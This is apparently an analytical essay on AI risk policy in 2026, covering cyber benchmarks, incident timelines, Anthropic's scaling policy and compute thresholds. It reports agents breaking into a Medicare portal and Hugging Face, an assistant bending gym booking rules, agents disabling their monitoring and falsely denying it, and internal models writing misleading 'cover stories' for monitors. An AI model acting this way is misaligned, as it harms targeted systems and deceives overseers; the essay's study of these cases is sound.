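Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on how large an advance Mythos Preview was. It separated finding a flaw from exploiting one, which means working out how to use it to crash a program or take it over. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

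The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws published across 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so part of the increase may have come from searching harder. Curl's code, which other AI tools had already examined, yielded one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

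If that is right, many defenders could have started before April with models anyone could buy, but they lacked the money and staff to search and repair. Restricting one model doesn't provide these unless its developer also pays for the work, as Anthropic partly did.

As models get better at exploiting flaws, defenders also have less time to act once a patch exists. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The convention of waiting 45 days after a patch to publish a flaw's details protects users much less if attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. The "about 2 months" in the table may therefore be too slow for some software, even though it fits comfortably within the buffer.

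Mythos Preview's leap didn't lengthen the buffer as much as one might expect. If it was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models were six or seven months behind the trend, they should have needed 13 or 14 months to match it. They took about seven. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI's interval is wide and AISI used different tests. Still, defenders shouldn't assume that an unusually strong model gives them unusually long to prepare. The next buffer has already begun, since AISI has found that OpenAI's newest models can complete its hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed.

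### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

When prevention fails, adapting depends on people finding out quickly enough to repair the damage and warn others. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. The best-documented case is a breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

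OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

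| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing past agent activity | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
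| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI's delays account for 83 of the 97 days. For the first 54 days, it apparently hadn't noticed what its agent had done. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, while the portal still had a flaw that anyone else might have found. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, such as the European limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, could have removed most of those 29 days, but only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened the first 54.

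The government was quicker but still slow. An email about a foreign company's AI breaking into a health portal sat in a general inbox for almost 36 hours, then waited over a weekend. A dedicated contact for AI incidents would be a cheap improvement, and it would help regardless of which company or model caused the next incident.

The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the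 incident gave it another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

That is a real response, but AI development continued in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra, a much stronger model, on September 3, a week before it sent the email. If the planned law passes in 2027, it will come at least six months after the breach. By then, open-weight models may well be as capable as the agent that caused the breach.

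iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI's agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive argues that defenses which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face is a technology company with specialists on hand, unlike most hospitals.

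In both cases the developer was slow to discover what its agent had done. On July 24, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency published a warning about the Hugging Face attack (ASD, 2026). At that point, nobody in the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach, which had happened five weeks earlier.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

All of these defenses assume that people can correct their mistakes, which Scher and colleagues think would be impossible after a superintelligence took control. They think a good record of recovering from small incidents is little evidence that people could recover from a large one.

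The usual reply is that failures will probably be smaller and visible at first. Weak systems should misbehave before strong ones do, and less competently, so people will have chances to learn while the damage is still limited.

How much this helps depends on how often a warning leads to a repair. Suppose a share q of failures is irreversible, and each of the others has a chance s of prompting a repair that prevents the irreversible kind. The chance that the repair comes first is

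(1 − q)s / ((1 − q)s + q)

Suppose 1% of failures are irreversible and half of the rest prompt an effective repair. The repair then comes before the first irreversible failure 98% of the time. If only 5% of the rest prompt a repair, that falls to 83%. If stronger AI makes 30% of failures irreversible, it is only 54%, even when half of the rest prompt a repair. These figures are invented, but they help separate two disagreements. Supporters of a halt tend to think that the share of irreversible failures will rise sharply as AI gets stronger, while people who favor adapting tend to expect a large share of the other failures to prompt effective repairs.

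The incidents so far support the reply on one point. AI agents have attacked real targets without causing a catastrophe, so at least some failures have come in small forms first. The public could see some of these failures. In August an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The day after the news broke, ASD (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts their users never approved. The attack on Hugging Face also had a large effect on opinion, since it was one of the two developments that led Amodei to call for slowing down.

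They are less reassuring about whether people will notice the warnings. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by looking back through billions of agent runs, and the agent hadn't obviously tried to hide. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. People did detect these cases, which counts in favor of the reply. But supporters of a halt worry most about systems that weaken oversight and conceal it, and a published list of incidents can't include those that nobody detected.

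It is also unclear whether the warnings have led to a lasting fix. OpenAI had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, yet AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations. No real target was harmed, and testing is supposed to find such faults in simulation. Still, the finding is evidence that several months, extensive publicity and a strong commercial incentive were not enough to remove a known fault.

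## How combinations of the stances fail

Most policies combine the stances. For example, a developer might test a model, promise to hold it back if the results look bad, and publish enough for others to prepare. These parts depend on each other. The promise only works if the test gives a clear answer, and others can only prepare if somebody reports what the test found. A policy can therefore fail even when every part looks sensible. Recent AI policy offers five examples, some still unfolding.

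### A trigger nobody can read

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a framework and that 11 others have followed. The policy was an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky describes. It set out an ascending series of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, expecting to define them once the dangers were clearer.

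Some employees presented the promise as firm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast. But both the trigger and the response loosened over time:

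| Version | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model reaches a capability level, according to tests chosen in advance | Pause or delay until the safeguards are ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic can no longer argue that a model is far enough from a threshold | The same, but Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent ones |
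| February 2026 | For AI research, a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Publish risk reports and pursue public safety goals, with delays only in some situations that depend on competitors |

Anthropic (2026) wrote, in explaining the February version, that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

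Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results made a weak case for action. Meanwhile, American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels were also more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

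Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and Anthropic can't match them. To keep either promise, Anthropic would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models or safeguards, which companies usually keep secret.

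Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause. The more burdensome a response is, the more tempting it is to read an unclear test result as reassuring. When the response was manageable, as with the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, unclear results did much less damage.

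Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit openly that it would not keep the promise, but that breaking it will make future agreements harder to trust because people had relied on it. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable but still wants the company to answer for abandoning it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about the constraints. They note, however, that the change gave up the credible signal of danger that a pause would have been, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect.

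Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Under the July text, Anthropic meets the threshold for AI research if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not yet". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but a rule with a threshold at 2 depends on that distinction.

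On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that expectations might reasonably count because, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the decision.

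Once the threshold is met, the policy commits Anthropic to keep and analyze records of its AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment and report on the results. These measures are useful but don't slow anything down. On November 30 the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. It has lasted less than a week and applies to releases rather than training.

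### A forecast frozen into a number

A compute threshold in a law rests on a forecast that models above the line will need oversight and those below it mostly won't. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in a law later that year, and New York uses it too. European negotiators agreed on 10^25 in late 2023.

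Over time, such a threshold can include outdated models and exclude more capable ones. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so an identical model trained today would exceed the European threshold despite being far behind the frontier. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 9 × 10^24 operations. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation threefold each year, this run would be equivalent to 27 × 9 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 operations with 2023 methods. That is about 12 times GPT-4's total, yet the newer model would fall below the threshold.

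Algorithms are only part of the problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind recent gains. California counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, but the same number of operations can add a little ability or a lot, depending on the tasks a model practices. The count misses gains from distillation and from running a finished model for longer. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps design the next model. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks this help probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

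The gap may already matter because, going by McCandlish's figure, California's duties for new frontier models may not apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic publishes much of the same information anyway, but a law is meant to bind companies that wouldn't publish it voluntarily.

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a threshold is only meant to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the threshold spares most small companies the cost of compliance. Nobody has found another measure with both advantages. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* still proposed a compute threshold to decide which models must undergo independent testing.

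This is a good reason to have a threshold, but not to leave it unchanged. The European Commission can amend its threshold and can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European approach is therefore less likely to keep relying on an old forecast. A law could also cover any model that matches a regulated one on agreed tests, though companies might then game the tests, as Kaplan warns they could with perplexity.

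### A forecast that speeds up the race

Forecasts of AI can change how fast companies build it. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by four months and is considering a six-month pause, which would leave it two months behind. It expects to gain one month on the rival each year after that, so it would draw level in two years. It therefore expects to finish ahead if it thinks decisive AI is ten years away, but to lose if it thinks decisive AI is one year away. The shorter forecast makes the pause look much riskier, even if the company cares just as much about safety. Its rival can make the same calculation, and if both then hurry, decisive AI arrives sooner.

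The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* used its short timeline partly to argue that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In 2026, the safety researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called racing "the right move", and not only for profit. Davidad had thought voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement to contain an intelligence explosion, but no longer found that outcome plausible.

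Forecasts about competitors can have a similar effect. Anthropic changed its policy partly because it expected that rivals might continue without strong safeguards if it paused. It acknowledged in February that this situation had "not yet arisen". Its rivals can now point to the change as evidence that even a cautious company won't wait for them. Mowshowitz expects the change to make them less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Williams and Freund worry that they will use it as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Even if Anthropic's expectation was correct, acting on it made rivals more likely to continue without strong safeguards.

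Even measurements might intensify the race. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. A regulator might see that as a reason to intervene, while a competitor might see it as a reason to spend more. Anthropic's redactions may limit that effect, but they also leave the public with less information than the companies have.

The best reply is that the same forecasts also lead people to favor slowing down. The AI Futures Project has some of the shortest timelines and wants a pause, and even Amodei, who opposes one, cites the faster pace of progress as a reason to slow down. A short timeline supports racing only if the winner can control what it builds and a joint slowdown isn't available.

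Hiding forecasts would mainly keep governments and hospitals from preparing. It would not stop the companies, which have better information than anyone else. Forecasters can do some good by stating their assumptions and pairing each date with the chance that whoever reaches that point first will lose control. A government that publishes an alarming forecast should also have an offer ready for its rivals, because otherwise their obvious response is to speed up.

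### Strong models behind closed doors

Holding back a dangerous model is a form of steering, and it can leave people who need to adapt without warning. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models internal and possibly give outsiders access only through specific products in fields such as science.

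Suppose a developer finishes a model with a new hacking skill in month 0, and open-weight models match it in month 12 whatever the developer does. These invented figures show how much notice hospitals and grid operators would get:

| What the developer does | When outsiders learn of the skill | Notice before open-weight models have it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model in month 3 | Month 3 | 9 months |
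| Keeps the model and its test results secret | Month 12 | None |
| Keeps the model but publishes its test results in month 1 | Month 1 | 11 months |

Secrecy would use up the entire adaptation buffer. The public would also keep judging AI by weaker models, so voters and legislators would see less reason to prepare.

Keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe either, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An internal model can also help build its successor, so AI research may speed up while the products on sale stay the same.

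There is still a good case for holding such models back. Criminals can't use a model that isn't public, and rivals can't distill it from its answers. If open-weight developers depend heavily on distillation, they might need well over 12 months to catch up. The model's developer also gains time to fix faults before millions of people rely on it.

The third row of the table keeps most of these benefits. Developers can restrict access to a model without restricting information about what it can do, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires some disclosure. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk analysis within 30 days. But Anthropic makes the determination itself.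 California requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but doesn't require them to publish the summaries.

The August risk report shows what outsiders can miss. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its two versions. The public version said that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two, while the private one added that it was "plausible" the overall factor exceeded two. Neither statement was false, but a government reading only the public version would have felt less urgency. This kind of gap matters more since the November pause on releases, because outsiders can no longer learn about Anthropic's newest models by using them.

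### Waiting for evidence

Each stance can become a reason to put off another. A government that expects to block dangerous models may neglect its power grid, and one that trusts its resilience may not regulate. In AI policy, the most common version has been to gather evidence first and delay building the ability to act.

Amodei's June essay openly acknowledges this problem. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't say exactly how they would appear or how to test for them. It feared that early rules would impose pointless work while missing the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws that could provide evidence for stricter rules later. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had clearly arrived and worried that policymakers were "at least a year out of step". Transparency had provided some of the evidence of those risks, but the government still had no general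 law for acting on it.

The essay proposes such a law, modeled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check frontier models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei added that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." About three months later, in September, Amodei was calling for the whole frontier to slow down. Amodei had underestimated how soon the next step would be needed, even after describing the harm of waiting.

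OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation that June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it clause by clause and finds that its main duties depend on measurements that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint leaves the government's testing center to develop the methods with the companies it would be testing. The center also could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

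Khan's most important warning is that California's working AI law might disappear long before its federal replacement could function. Congress could override state AI laws in a single vote, but building the federal tests and training auditors would take years. Even agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

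Several parties can also end up waiting for each other. Anthropic says it can't adopt the strictest safeguards alone, so it needs governments to require them of everyone. Governments want clear evidence first, but the evidence stays ambiguous because tests are weak and models change faster than researchers can study them. Each party has a defensible reason to wait, and development continues. Williams and Freund suggest one way out. They argue that if Anthropic believes this is a collective problem, by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals since June are a step in that direction.

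There is some case for waiting, because rules written before anyone understands a technology often regulate the wrong thing, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. But this is a reason to delay deciding what to require, and a much weaker reason to delay hiring testers, giving an agency legal authority or defining an incident. A legislature could also set an end date for the wait, so that it doesn't continue by default. For example, it could give an agency the power to block releases from a fixed date unless legislators voted to postpone that date.

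### What a sound mixture requires

A sound mixture of the stances needs a trigger that people can tell has been met. Someone other than the developer should run the test, and the rule should say in advance what happens if the result is unclear. If an unclear result counts as a pass, the rule will probably fail when evidence is hardest to get. If it counts as a trigger, there will be false alarms, so the first response should be mild enough for people to accept them. An unclear result might require closer monitoring, a worse one might delay release, and only strong evidence would stop training. With graduated responses like these, the developer has less to lose by admitting that its model has triggered the first one.

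It also needs a response that someone is able and obliged to carry out. An agency needs staff, access to the model, legal authority and a deadline. If the agency misses the deadline, the release should wait, at least briefly. A company can make a similar promise, but the obligation is weak as long as the company can rewrite the promise on its own.

Finally, some defenses must work even if the trigger fails. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people read a trigger in time, a 60% chance that the responsible body then acts, and an 80% chance that its action prevents the harm. The whole chain works 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 34% of the time. Now add defenses, such as backup power and tested recovery plans, that would halve whatever harm still occurs:

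| Policy | Share of the expected harm that remains |
|---|---|
| Trigger and response only | 66% |
| The same, with the chance of reading the trigger raised to 95% | 54% |
| Trigger and response, with defenses that start only if people read the trigger | 48% |
| Trigger and response, with defenses already in place | 33% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a grid operator shouldn't wait for the alarm that is supposed to stop a dangerous model. Defenses added only after the alarm are worth less than the same defenses added earlier, because they will be missing whenever the alarm fails.

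The table assumes that defenses can halve the harm. Backup power would do little against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control, so protection against such an escape depends almost entirely on the trigger and the response. The trigger would have to be set well below the feared level of ability, which would cause more false alarms, and the power to respond would have to exist before the first alarm.
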